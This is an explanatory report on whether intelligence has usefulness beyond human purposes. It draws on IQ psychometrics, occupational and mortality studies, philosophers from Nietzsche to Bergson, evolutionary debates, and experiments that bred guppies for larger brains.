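# Whether intelligence is useful for anything beyond human purposes

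## What do intelligence tests measure, and what would objective utility be?

Psychologists use the word intelligence for a broad ability to reason, solve unfamiliar problems and learn from experience. They have measured it with standard tests since the early twentieth century, and people who score well do better, on average, at school and at work. But humans wrote the tests and set up the schools and firms. A sceptic can therefore hold that intelligence is useful only relative to human purposes, such as those in science or medicine, a view this report calls the relativity claim. People who reject it tend to reply that intelligence has "objective" utility, but it is not obvious what that phrase means. Both sides rely on ideas about what a test score is and what utility is, and those ideas need careful examination.

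### From answers to an IQ

An intelligence test is a collection of short problems with agreed answers. Test makers try out many more problems than they need, then discard those that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong. They also discard problems that people who do well on the rest of the test are no more likely than others to get right. The Moray House test No. 12, which Scottish schools used in the 1940s, is a typical example. It has 71 items of verbal and non-verbal reasoning, a time limit of 45 minutes and a maximum score of 76, because some items earn more than one point.

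A raw score of 53 out of 76 means little by itself. The test maker therefore gives the test to a large sample of people of the same age and expresses each score as a distance from the sample's average, measured in standard deviations (SD). The SD describes how widely scores spread. By convention, the average becomes 100 and one SD becomes 15 points. Among the Scottish children whose later lives researchers could trace, the average was 37.1 and the SD was 15.7, so a child who scored 53 was almost exactly one SD above the average. That child's IQ would be about 115, higher than roughly 84 per cent of the others.

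An IQ score is a person's rank relative to other people. The scale has no natural zero, so an IQ of 140 does not represent twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70. If everyone's reasoning improved by the same large amount and the test makers recalibrated the test on a new sample, the average would still be 100. IQ scores therefore cannot show how much intelligence people have in absolute terms, or whether it is a lot.

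### The general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as number series and memory for digits. The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in schoolchildren in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, which he called *g*, explained it.

Spearman assumed that each test score is partly due to *g* and partly due to something peculiar to that test. A test's "loading" is its correlation with *g*. (A correlation runs from 0, for no relation, to 1, for a perfect one, and is negative when one thing falls as the other rises.) On Spearman's assumption, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. In an invented example with loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for number series and 0.6 for digit memory, vocabulary and number series should correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and digit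 memory at 0.48, and number series and digit memory at 0.42. An analyst who has only these three correlations can work out the loadings by hand. For vocabulary, 0.56 times 0.48, divided by 0.42, gives 0.64, whose square root is the loading of 0.8. With more tests, no set of loadings fits perfectly, so a computer looks for the set that comes closest. A person's *g* score is a weighted sum of their test scores, in which tests with high loadings count for more.

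The correlations between tests do not establish what *g* is in the brain. Godfrey Thomson, the Edinburgh psychologist behind the Moray House tests, pointed out that the same pattern would appear if the mind had many small, independent abilities and each test drew on a large, overlapping sample of them. His explanation and Spearman's are mathematically indistinguishable. In either case, *g* describes how people differ from one another, so it would vanish in a population of identical reasoners, however well they reasoned.

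### What scores predict at work

Psychologists judge a test by its validity, the correlation between scores and the outcome it is supposed to predict. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) gave general mental ability a validity of .51 for job performance, a figure that textbooks long repeated. In most studies, job performance meant a supervisor's rating. The figure comes from Hunter's earlier analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US Employment Service test, which covered over 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. Validity rose with the complexity of the work, from .23 in completely unskilled jobs to .58 in professional and managerial ones, and .51 is the value for the middle band.

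Hunter arrived at the correlation of .51 for those middle-band jobs by correcting the average observed correlation, .28, twice. The first correction, from .28 to .36, allowed for noise in the performance ratings, since supervisors disagree with one another and noisy ratings lower a correlation. The second, from .36 to .51, was for "range restriction". Firms do not hire at random, so researchers seldom see how the rejected applicants would have performed. If the people hired are more alike in ability than the people who applied, the correlation among employees understates the correlation among applicants. Hunter estimated that the spread of scores among employees was only .67 of the full spread.

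In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued against that second correction in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. About 80 per cent of the studies behind Hunter's figure had tested people already in the job, and in the rest the employers never saw the scores. No firm had therefore selected on this test, and hiring could narrow the range of scores only indirectly, through whatever the firm did select on. That effect is small. If a firm takes the best 30 per cent of applicants on an interview that correlates at .5 with ability, the spread of ability among those hired falls only to about .90 of its value among applicants. For the spread to fall to .67, nearly every firm would have had to use something close to another intelligence test and be extremely selective. A later batch of 264 studies with the same test and procedure showed a spread of .94. Sackett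 and colleagues therefore dropped the correction, added the later batch and two European reviews, and arrived at a validity of .31. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reported that some practitioners were relieved because they had never managed to reproduce the old values in their own firms.

Not everyone has accepted the new figure. Hunter, Schmidt and Le had argued in 2006 that earlier work put the correlation about 25 per cent too *low*. In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) point out that Hunter based his .67 on data rather than a guess, since the test's manual gives the spread of scores for every sample, and the samples did vary less than the workforce. They add that hiring is only one cause of the narrower spread, because people also move towards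 jobs that suit them, get promoted or get sacked. They concede that applicants for a given job vary about 10 per cent less than the workforce does, and would correct for that. By the standard formula, this correction lowers .51 to roughly .46, still well above .31.

The disagreement is partly about whom to compare the employees with. An employer wants to know how well a test sorts applicants, and for that purpose the case made by Sackett and colleagues seems stronger, especially given the later batch. Someone who asks how much intelligence matters to doing a job, across everyone who might conceivably do it, has a reason to prefer the wider comparison, which gives a higher number.

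The figures for this century are lower still. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples with 40,740 people and found an observed correlation of .16 between test scores and job performance, or .22 after corrections. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, also found a steep fall over time, which they attribute to education. Employers now ask for degrees, so applicants for a given job resemble one another more than they used to. If that is right, the fall is only weak evidence that the work itself needs less intelligence. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), including Ones and Viswesvaran, support continued use of the tests in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*. The dispute is over the size of the correlation. A correlation of .51 would mean that differences in test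 scores account for about 26 per cent of the variation in job performance, .31 about 10 per cent and .22 about 5 per cent.

### What scores predict about staying alive

On 4 June 1947, teachers across Scotland gave the Moray House test to 70,805 children, nearly everyone born in 1936. *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (Calvin, Batty and colleagues, 2017) matched their scores with death records up to the end of 2015, when the survivors were about 79. The study could follow 65,765 people, of whom 25,979 had died. Few studies of intelligence come so close to covering a whole population, and because the children took the test at 11, illnesses in later life cannot have lowered their scores.

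The results are hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.72 for one standard deviation means that when two groups' childhood scores differed by 15 IQ points, the higher-scoring group died of the disease at 72 per cent of the rate of the lower-scoring group, after adjusting for sex and exact age at the test.

| Cause of death | Hazard ratio per SD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory disease | 0.72 | 0.70–0.74 |
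| Coronary heart disease | 0.75 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Stroke | 0.76 | 0.73–0.79 |
| Injury | 0.81 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Smoking-related cancers | 0.82 | 0.80–0.84 |
| Digestive disease | 0.82 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Dementia | 0.84 | 0.78–0.90 |
| Suicide | 0.87 | 0.74–1.02 |
| Cancers not related to smoking | 0.96 | 0.93–1.00 |

*Childhood IQ and survival to 79* (Čukić, Brett and colleagues, 2017) found a ratio of 0.80 for death from any cause in the same cohort. The risk fell steadily as scores rose, across the whole range, so the result does not come only from a disadvantaged group at the bottom.

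Intelligence itself may keep people alive, or it may merely accompany something else that does. Growing up in a wealthier home explains only a little of the link. When Calvin and colleagues adjusted for the father's occupation, overcrowding at home and absence from school in a subsample with better records, the associations that held up in that subsample shrank by 7 to 26 per cent. Smoking explains more, at least for some diseases. In a second Scottish cohort, adjusting for it halved the association with lung cancer, but reduced most of the others by only 12 to 27 per cent. The contrast between the two groups of cancers in the table is perhaps the best evidence that behaviour matters. Higher scorers did better on cancers whose risk people could lower by not smoking, but had almost no advantage on the others.

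Another explanation is that some people's bodies work better overall, giving them both quicker brains and healthier hearts. Calvin and colleagues cite twin research suggesting that shared genes may explain much of the link. *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* also fits this view, since pressing a button quickly takes hardly any reasoning. The association is well established, but it is unclear how much of it is due to thinking, and more than one explanation could be true.

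These two bodies of evidence bear differently on the relativity claim. People invented the tasks in jobs and school examinations, and people usually rate the results. People also want to stay alive, but organisms were surviving for billions of years before anyone wanted anything, and a bacterium can fail to survive even though it has no projects. Even so, the Scottish figures describe human beings in a particular century, with cigarettes, shipyards and a health service, and a long life is not the same as fitness, which biologists define as an organism's success in surviving and leaving offspring.

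### Utility belongs to someone

In everyday speech, utility means usefulness, but in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, a utility function is a set of numbers that represents an agent's preferences. Suppose that Anna prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, and that she is equally happy with tea for certain or a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of coffee and a 40 per cent chance of water. If coffee gets the number 1 and water gets 0, tea must get 0.6. Assigning 120 to coffee, 80 to tea and 20 to water would work equally well, because tea is still 60 per cent of the way from water to coffee. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences among gambles obey a few rules of consistency has such a function, and that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

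So the numbers summarise Anna's preferences, not an amount of goodness in the coffee. Without Anna or some other agent, there would be no preferences to summarise, so "objective utility", taken literally, would be a preference that nobody has.

Whether something helps to reach a given goal is a matter of fact, not opinion. Boiling water kills the germs in it whether or not the person at the stove believes in germs. A sceptic who claimed only that usefulness depends on a goal would be right, but that is true of anything useful, not just intelligence. The contentious part of the relativity claim is its restriction to human goals.

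### What "objective" could mean

One way to understand objective utility is as goal-neutral usefulness, meaning usefulness for most possible goals, whoever has them. A good map, for example, helps both a pilgrim and a bandit who plans to rob him, and it would help a nonhuman agent that could read it. Something can be useful in this way without serving every goal, since a map doesn't help a traveller who wants to get lost. Goal-neutral usefulness still requires agents with goals, but it doesn't depend on what kind of agents they are.

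On another reading, the question is whether intelligence would be worth having even if it achieved nothing. Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else, from final value, which it has for its own sake. A train ticket has instrumental value. Its owner wants it only to get to an afternoon with an old friend, and if the line closes, the ticket is useless. Most people would want the afternoon for its own sake. Many things have both kinds of value, as health does for anyone who enjoys feeling well and also needs to get to work. If intelligence has final value, a mind that never solved a practical problem would still have something worth having.

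On a third reading, "objective" describes the measurement. A stone has the same mass whoever weighs it, and perhaps the amount of intelligence something has doesn't depend on who measures it either. IQ clearly isn't objective in this sense, because people chose its zero, its unit and its problems. But even an objective measure of intelligence wouldn't show that more intelligence is better, just as measuring a stone's mass doesn't show that heavier stones are better. People arguing about intelligence often switch between these three meanings, and it is easy to mistake a good argument about one for an argument about another.

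The usual candidate for a yardstick that doesn't depend on a human population is the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1936. His basic machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. For example, this table adds one to a binary number, starting from the right-hand end: on a 1, write 0 and move left; on a 0 or a blank, write 1 and stop. Given 1011 (eleven), the machine turns two 1s into 0s and then a 0 into a 1, leaving 1100 (twelve). A machine with this table can only add one, but Turing discovered that a single machine can imitate all the others. Its table contains rules for reading another machine's table off the tape and carrying it out step by step. Given the adding table and 1011, it also produces 1100, only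 more slowly. Given a different table, it can play chess or predict the tides. Because such a machine can run every program, it can be used to define the set of all problems that a computer could pose, without an examiner choosing them. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used it to build their measure of universal intelligence, which is an agent's weighted average success over all computable environments.

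## Why think that intelligence matters only to humans?

The relativity claim is older than the intelligence test. The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche made it in *On Truth and Lie in an Extra-Moral Sense*, an essay he drafted in 1873 but never published. The essay opens with a fable in which clever animals in a remote corner of the universe invent knowledge, but their star soon grows cold and they die. Nietzsche comments that for eternities the human intellect did not exist, and that when it disappears "nothing will have happened", because it has "no further mission that would lead beyond human life".

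If people could talk to a mosquito, he goes on, they would learn that it floats through the air with the same self-importance and feels that it is the centre of the world. A mosquito that judged everything by its importance to mosquitoes would conclude that mosquitoes matter most, and people would find this funny. But people judge the intellect by its importance to people, and they use the intellect to do it, so their high opinion of it is no better as evidence than the mosquito's high opinion of itself.

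Nietzsche did think the intellect had a use. In his view, it keeps humans alive, weak animals without horns or fangs, mostly by enabling them to flatter, lie, cheat and act a part. He thought people want truth for its agreeable consequences and care little for knowledge that has none. He also thought people partly create what they discover. Someone who makes up a definition of "mammal", inspects a camel and declares it a mammal has found a truth, but Nietzsche compares this to hiding something behind a bush and then finding it there.

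### A label for human success

In *What is intelligent life?*, a 2024 essay in the online magazine Aeon, the archaeologists Abigail Desmond and Michael Haslam describe intelligence as a label that people have given to a collection of separate traits. These traits helped human ancestors to thrive and appeared at different times. The last common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees, about 7 million years ago, could probably already use tools. Some kind of speech came much later, perhaps between 2 million and 500,000 years ago, and writing came within the past 10,000 years.

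Because the traits now develop together in children, a person who has one usually has the others. A stranger who speaks in complicated sentences can almost certainly plan dinner. People make the same inference about other species, where it may not work. A sea otter that cracks shells with a stone may or may not be able to count, plan ahead or recognise itself in a mirror.

Desmond and Haslam compare intelligence to a rainbow. Rainbows exist, but only for someone standing at a suitable angle to the sun and the water droplets. Their appearance also depends on the three types of colour receptor that most people have, and custom partly determines whether turquoise counts as blue or green. Similarly, they argue, the abilities grouped together as intelligence are real, but the dividing lines and the impression of a single thing come from the observer.

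They also have a theory about when people call something intelligent. A human ancestor without weapons had no chance against a leopard, so it helped to notice neighbours who had survived one, whether by digging a pit, sharpening a stick or shouting to a friend in a tree. Such cases draw attention because someone gets a surprisingly good result, but what counts as surprising depends on the observer. People are impressed when the California ground squirrel disguises its scent by chewing shed rattlesnake skin and rubbing it on its fur, but not when it freezes in front of a car. Yet both habits usually keep the squirrel alive, since freezing hides it from predators that watch for movement. Surprise also fades. People stopped treating chess as a mark of true intelligence once machines could beat grandmasters.

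Desmond and Haslam say that when people ask whether an animal is intelligent, they are really asking whether it does things the human way. They compare the concept of intelligence to a cookie cutter in the shape of human success, which people press onto other species. Grasses have spread across the world without planning anything, and planarian worms can regrow any part of their bodies, but neither would do well on a human test.

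### Tools to make tools

The French philosopher Henri Bergson also traced intelligence to practical needs but came to a different conclusion. Chapter 2 of his *Creative Evolution* (1911) proposes that people would call their species *Homo faber*, man the maker, instead of *Homo sapiens* if they could put aside their pride. For Bergson, intelligence is the ability to make artificial objects, "especially tools to make tools", and to keep varying them. An animal that acts on instinct has its tools built in. A wasp that paralyses its victim by stinging its nerve centres performs like a skilled surgeon, but its equipment and skill suit only that operation. A made tool is clumsier and takes effort, but it can have any shape and serve any purpose.

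Toolmaking also requires a grasp of relations, such as cause and effect, that hold between all sorts of things, whereas the wasp behaves as if it knew about one thing, the body of its prey. Bergson's example in *Creative Evolution* is a schoolboy who knows that the teacher is about to dictate a fraction and draws the line before he hears either number. A relation is an empty form like that fraction, so anything can fill it, including things that are of no use. On this account, intelligence arose for practical reasons but is not confined to practical matters.

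Bergson thought the origins of human intelligence still shaped what it does well. People work mainly with solid objects, which stay in place and can be divided, so human thinking excels at geometry but makes mistakes about movement and life. He called the intellect "relative to the needs of action". Unlike Nietzsche, though, he took this as a reason to trust the intellect about matter. He argued that a mind born to dream could be wrong about everything, but one that has to act on matter and cope with the results must get something right about it.

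Bergson probably underestimated what reasoning can discover about life. He thought it would be difficult to name a biological discovery made by pure reasoning, but in 1955 Francis Crick argued, largely from first principles, that cells must contain adaptor molecules that match the genetic code to the building blocks of proteins. Biochemists found them within a few years.

Together, these writers give three arguments for the relativity claim. The first is based on the origin of the concept of intelligence, the second on the fact that humans choose the tests for it, and the third on the absence of any purpose in the universe. A person can accept one and reject the others.

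### The origin of the concept

Desmond and Haslam's history suggests an argument. People acquired the concept of intelligence because it helped them spot useful traits in one another. The concept therefore reflects human needs, and there is no reason to expect it to pick out anything that matters elsewhere.

The premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from it. People presumably acquired the concept of heat because fires burn and cold winters kill, yet temperature also determines whether a lake freezes on a planet that nobody has visited. Dismissing an idea because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Desmond and Haslam point out that the word "phlogiston", an old name for a substance that burnable things supposedly contained, did not guarantee that the substance existed. That is true, but humans invented the word "oxygen" too. Chemists gave up phlogiston because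 the theory fitted the evidence badly, not because humans had invented the word. Metals, for instance, gain weight when they burn.

The rainbow comparison also gives the argument little support. Which light counts as red depends on human eyes and habits, but leaves absorb more red light than green, and this affects how plants grow. Even when people divide something arbitrarily, the underlying differences can be real and matter to other organisms.

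Desmond and Haslam's story gives some reason to think that the concept of intelligence refers to something real. Noticing intelligence could have helped people to survive leopards only if the neighbours they noticed really were better than average at dealing with leopards.

The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry, in *On IQ and Other Sciencey Descriptions of Minds* (2025), defends a general version of this reply. People describe minds for practical purposes, such as predicting, judging and getting along with one another. Their descriptions still often pick out what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns, which exist in people's behaviour and abilities however anyone describes them. Curry thinks that IQ is one of these patterns, even though he doubts that it corresponds to any working part of the mind. His argument concerns human minds, so it does not show that the pattern matters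 to anything else. A pattern can be real and still be useful only to humans, as a talent for crosswords is.

Nietzsche was more careful than his fable suggests. He thought that people make categories by ignoring differences, as when they call countless unequal leaves "leaf". But he would not assert that these categories fail to match the essence of things, because that would be "just as indemonstrable as its opposite". His argument therefore supports doubt about whether intelligence is a category that exists in nature, but doesn't show that it isn't one.

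A defender can drop the appeal to origins and argue instead that intelligence is a collection of independent traits that come together only in humans. If so, it isn't a single thing that could be useful or useless to anyone else. Serpico (2018) argues similarly in *What kind of kind is intelligence?* that psychology's general intelligence "does not carve psychological nature at its joints". This argument is much better than the appeal to origins because it depends on what intelligence is like now, not on how people came to talk about it. Correlations between human test scores cannot refute it, since they don't show whether the same abilities would go together in an octopus.

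But even if the word "intelligence" covers a jumble of abilities, each ability can still be useful. Desmond and Haslam describe jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it even when the prey is out of sight. They say that this discovery surprised people but changed nothing about what the spiders had been doing. Planning was getting spiders to their prey before any human was there to notice. If biologists stopped using the word "intelligence", they could still ask how planning helps a spider.

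Intelligence can also be defined without mentioning humans. In *Social Function of Intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that an animal shows intelligence when it changes its behaviour on the basis of valid inference from evidence. By "valid" he meant only that the inference is logically sound, and he deliberately left open how the animal benefits. The definition is very broad, and whether an animal meets it does not depend on whether anyone is surprised, though a sceptic might say that humans chose it because they are good at inference. It also doesn't settle whether this kind of intelligence benefits the animal at all.

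### The choice of tests

The argument from tests is that people choose the problems, so a high score shows only that someone is good at what the test makers value. Test makers with different values would choose different problems, and different people would score highest.

Evidence from outside Western schools gives this argument some support. In *Street Smarts*, Curry (2021) reports that the Chewa people of Zambia include obedience and cooperation in their idea of intelligence, and that the Luo of Kenya have four words for it, based on knowledge, respect, practice and initiative. He concludes that when people call someone intelligent in everyday speech, they mean that the person is comparatively good at solving intellectual problems the speaker considers worth solving.

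His most striking example is a study by the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko in Usenge, a village in Kenya. More than 95 per cent of the children there had illnesses caused by parasites, and they treated themselves and others with herbal medicines. The researchers tested how well the children knew and could apply these remedies, and gave them conventional intelligence tests. Skill with the remedies did not correlate with scores on a test of abstract reasoning, and correlated negatively with scores on a vocabulary test in English, the language of their schools. Many families placed little value on formal schooling, and some people refused to take bookish children as apprentices.

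The negative correlation is fairly easy to explain without giving up on a general ability. A child who spends the day on English has less time to learn about plants, and a vocabulary test partly measures how the child spent that time. The lack of correlation with abstract reasoning is harder to explain. If such reasoning were useful for almost everything, one might expect the better reasoners to have learned more about medicine that they and their families needed. Perhaps that knowledge depended instead on having a grandmother who knew the plants. A single study in one village can't settle the question, but it is a reason not to assume that whatever helps at a desk helps everywhere.

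Every culture that researchers have investigated has some notion of intelligence, and Curry thinks that this notion always involves solving problems better than other people do. Someone can be better by finding a solution where others find none, by learning faster or by understanding a method well enough to use it on new problems. The choice of problems varies between cultures. This suggests that judgements of intelligence are relative to whoever makes them, which differs from the relativity claim because it gives no special role to the human species. If the standard can differ between a Kenyan village and an American suburb, it could presumably differ again for a nonhuman agent with problems of its own.

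The human choice of a test doesn't determine what the test detects. Friedrich Mohs ranked minerals by which ones scratch which, and he picked ten of them for his scale, but hardness also affects how quickly a river wears away its bed. No one chose the puzzles in the Moray House test for their bearing on heart disease, yet the scores predicted deaths from it. Whatever explains the link, the test detected something its makers weren't looking for.

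The sceptic can reasonably reply that Mohs's scale works beyond the laboratory because geologists have checked it against rocks in the field, whereas intelligence tests have been checked almost entirely on humans, who share bodies, needs and institutions. Even a test that predicts success across many human situations has been checked in only a small fraction of possible situations. Desmond and Haslam ask whether a mantis shrimp, which sees a wide range of colours and strikes with great force, would care that humans can beat it at checkers. Success on human tests is therefore weak evidence about whether intelligence is useful to anything very unlike a human. But it isn't evidence that intelligence is useless to such beings, and the sceptic needs evidence of that to conclude that intelligence matters only to humans.

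### The absence of a cosmic purpose

Nietzsche's fable contains the most sweeping argument. Something is useful only if it serves a purpose. The universe as a whole has no purpose, and humanity's disappearance will make no difference to it. Intelligence can therefore serve only human purposes.

If the universe has no purpose, as many philosophers and scientists would accept, then intelligence doesn't serve one. But neither do wings, eyes, roots, immune systems or any other ability, so this is no reason to single out intelligence. Nobody concludes that wings are useful only relative to human purposes, since they are useful to mosquitoes.

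Many purposes belong neither to the universe nor to human beings. Nietzsche's mosquito has a world of its own with itself at the centre, and if it has needs, whatever helps to meet them is useful to it. The absence of a cosmic purpose is therefore no reason to count only people and leave out mosquitoes or any other agents that may exist.

The cooling star adds a sense of futility but little to the argument. An umbrella is useful in this afternoon's rain even though the umbrella and its owner will eventually be gone. If a use had to last for ever to count, nothing would have been useful to anyone. The relativity claim would then be false too, because intelligence would not be useful even to humans.

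A defender of Nietzsche can reply that his target was human pride. People don't usually claim that wings give a species a special place in the universe, but they do claim this for the intellect, and they use their intellect to judge the claim. That is a fair complaint, and it gives people a reason to discount their own enthusiasm. But discounting a biased judgment only leaves the question open, and answering it requires looking at what intelligence does.

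Another reply starts from Nietzsche's view that the intellect shows its main powers in deception. If its chief use is to fool other people, it could be useless to a being that had no people to fool. This seems exaggerated as a description of the whole intellect, since finding water or building a shelter doesn't require anyone to deceive. In the second part of the essay, Nietzsche himself describes a less servile intellect, which, once free of need, treats its concepts as a scaffolding to climb on and a toy to break up and put back together. Whether such activity is valuable for its own sake is a separate question.

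### What is left of the relativity claim

A sceptic who gives up these three inferences would still be right that usefulness requires someone or something with a goal, that human interests shaped the concept of intelligence and the tests for it, and that the abilities people group together may not form a group anywhere else. The last point fits with present-day research, which Serpico (2025), in *Intelligence*, describes as pluralist, with different accounts of intelligence for different explanatory and practical aims. It also means that a question such as "Are crows more intelligent than octopuses?" may have no single answer.

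None of this implies that the abilities themselves help only humans. To conclude that, the sceptic needs the factual premise that inference, planning, learning and the rest do little or nothing for anything whose body, surroundings or goals are unlike a human's. Desmond and Haslam stop short of asserting this premise. They argue that intelligence is a human category and that most life gets by without it. Their grasses and worms support the second point well, but an organism can flourish without an ability that is very useful to another, as grass does without eyes. To decide whether the premise is true, we need evidence about what organisms that learn and plan gain or lose by doing so.

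## Does intelligence pay in nature, where no human sets the goal?

Fitness is a useful measure because no human chose it. To find out whether sharp hearing benefits owls, a biologist can count how many sharp-eared and dull-eared owls survive and how many owlets they raise. The biologist decides what to count but doesn't control which owls starve. The same method works for learning and planning. If these abilities were useless outside human projects, animals with more of them would leave no more descendants than their rivals, and probably fewer, because brains use a lot of energy.

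### Is it "stupid to be smart"?

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert thinks the history of life fits this gloomy prediction fairly well, at least for high intelligence. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), he points out that hardly any species has ever had much abstract intelligence, the ability to reason about things other than managing one's own body. He finds this odd even if such intelligence brings no benefit, because evolution explores at random, and chance alone should have kept raising the level of the cleverest species on Earth. For most of the history of life, that level rose very slowly if at all.

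Wolpert suggests that a high level of abstract intelligence is rare because it usually lowers an organism's fitness overall. He finds this simpler than the explanation that a clever brain is so complicated that natural selection needs a billion years to produce one. He doubts that explanation because eyes, immune systems and the ability to follow one voice in a noisy room also depend on very complicated machinery, and all of them are common.

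There is good evidence that intelligence takes a lot of energy. Gram for gram, the brain uses far more than most other organs, and it still uses a lot at rest. Wolpert also cites research suggesting that brains save effort wherever possible, for instance by predicting sensory input and processing mainly the errors. He infers that humans have little more brainpower than their ancestors needed as social omnivores on the African savanna, and he suspects that they therefore cannot understand some of reality.

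But a rare trait can be very useful to the organisms that have it. Powered flight evolved only in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, yet swallows clearly benefit from it. High intelligence may similarly require things that few lineages have, such as a rich diet, a long childhood or limbs that can hold a tool. Wolpert's point about eyes and immune systems shows that complexity alone doesn't make a trait rare, but not that intelligence has no unusual prerequisites. His argument also concerns the sort of reasoning that leads to science. Simple learning is common, even in flies, and could be useful in many places where a talent for physics would not be.

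Wolpert himself raises a difficulty for the view that humans value intelligence only because they happen to have it. Human science and mathematics have changed the Earth's surface far more than the activities of any other single species. He points out that these changes are obvious to other species too, many of which humans have wiped out. Dutch sailors' ships, for example, affected dodos whether or not the dodos shared the sailors' values.

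Humans now number about eight billion, which is extraordinary for a large ape. By the standard of fitness, their abilities have benefited them greatly so far, though it is too early to know how long this will last. Their large effect on the biosphere is not in itself evidence of a benefit, since an asteroid can also transform the biosphere.

Wolpert adds that the credit may not belong to intelligence alone. Some whales might understand as much as people do but lack the bodies to build anything with that understanding. He also admits that if high intelligence has such large drawbacks, it is puzzling that humans, whose ancestors had to avoid lions, can do particle physics. One possibility he raises is that this talent is a by-product of traits that evolved for other reasons.

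### Mayr and Sagan

In 1995, the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan disagreed about the same history while debating whether it was worth listening for radio signals from other planets, which depends partly on how often intelligence evolves. Their exchange appeared in the newsletter *Bioastronomy News*, and the Planetary Society reprinted it as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996).

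Mayr observed that traits that selection favours tend to evolve repeatedly. Eyes and light-producing organs have each evolved scores of times. He estimated that there have been perhaps 50 billion species, of which only one acquired the kind of intelligence needed for a civilisation. He saw two possible reasons: selection may not favour high intelligence at all, or high intelligence may be extraordinarily hard to acquire.

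Mayr argued that intelligence is hard to acquire. He noted that brains need so much energy that only warm-blooded animals have even a moderate degree of intelligence. The human line got its big brain in the last 6 per cent of the time since it split from the chimpanzees. He cited a suggestion that before big brains could evolve, mothers had to stop living in trees, because they had to carry babies who were helpless while their brains finished growing.

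Sagan agreed that evolution has no foresight. But he thought that smart organisms do better than stupid ones, "other things being equal", and he saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Many routes might lead to intelligence, each unlikely, but the chance that a species somewhere would take one could still be substantial.

Mayr thought life on Earth refuted the idea that it is better to be smart. If it were, he argued, bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart. Of more than 28 major groups of animals, only the one that includes the vertebrates clearly did, with octopuses and their relatives as a doubtful second case. Sagan replied that some early microbes did give rise to smart organisms, because humans descend from them. He also accused Mayr of relying on the example of Earth while ignoring that intelligence had evolved there with billions of years to spare.

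Sagan's principle applies only "other things being equal", and they often aren't. A bacterium that used energy for planning would divide more slowly, and its simpler neighbours would soon outnumber it. Mayr's examples show that intelligence isn't a net benefit to every organism, which is compatible with Sagan's principle. But if other things were hardly ever equal, the principle would be true but of little interest.

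Mayr's count of species has a different weakness, which is that it fits both of his explanations. High intelligence could be rare because selection doesn't favour it, which would mean it isn't useful, or because it is hard to acquire, in which case it could still be very useful to the few species that have it. The 50 billion species also weren't independent trials. Hundreds of thousands of beetle species, for example, inherited the same small body with no room for a large brain. A better test would be to give an animal slightly more intelligence and see how it gets on.

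### Guppies bred for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues did something close to this with guppies, small fish from the streams of Trinidad. They set out to breed fish with larger brains for their body size. Weighing a brain meant killing the fish, so they let 75 pairs breed first and then weighed the parents' brains. Bigger fish have bigger brains, so the researchers scored each parent by how far its brain weight was above or below that expected for its body length. They then bred from the offspring of the 15 highest-scoring and the 15 lowest-scoring pairs, and repeated this in each generation. They ran the experiment three times in parallel to guard against flukes. The two groups soon differed in brain size by up to 13.8 per cent, although their bodies were the same size.

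At first, the evidence that the larger-brained animals were better at learning came from a single task, in which large-brained females did better than small-brained ones. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed a link between brain size and learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended the link in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found further support in males. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, they reported that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males did.

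In a later test, reported in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (2020), researchers gave 96 females a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching. Selection had by then produced a difference of 15.4 per cent in brain size and 11.9 per cent in neuron number, but brain size made no difference to the strategies the females used. So the larger brains seem to help with some kinds of learning but not all.

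The large-brained guppies, however, had smaller guts and produced about 15 per cent fewer offspring. Guts and brains both use a lot of energy, so an animal that devotes more to one may have less for the other. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped to propose this trade-off in the 1990s, was wary of extending the result beyond guppies. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she pointed out that different species may make different trade-offs to support large brains, and said that she would like to see similar work on mammals such as mice.

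The most direct test of fitness exposed guppies to a predator. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) built six artificial streams with shallows where guppies could take refuge. They put 800 guppies in each stream. Half were female, and half of each sex had large brains. After giving the fish six weeks to settle in, they added a pike cichlid, which ambushes guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week for 13 weeks.

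| | Large-brained fish alive at the end | Small-brained fish alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males | 38.3% | 40.0% |

The difference between the two groups of females is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small difference between the males could easily be. Perhaps the males did not benefit because the large-brained ones were also more colourful, and bright colours attract predators as well as females.

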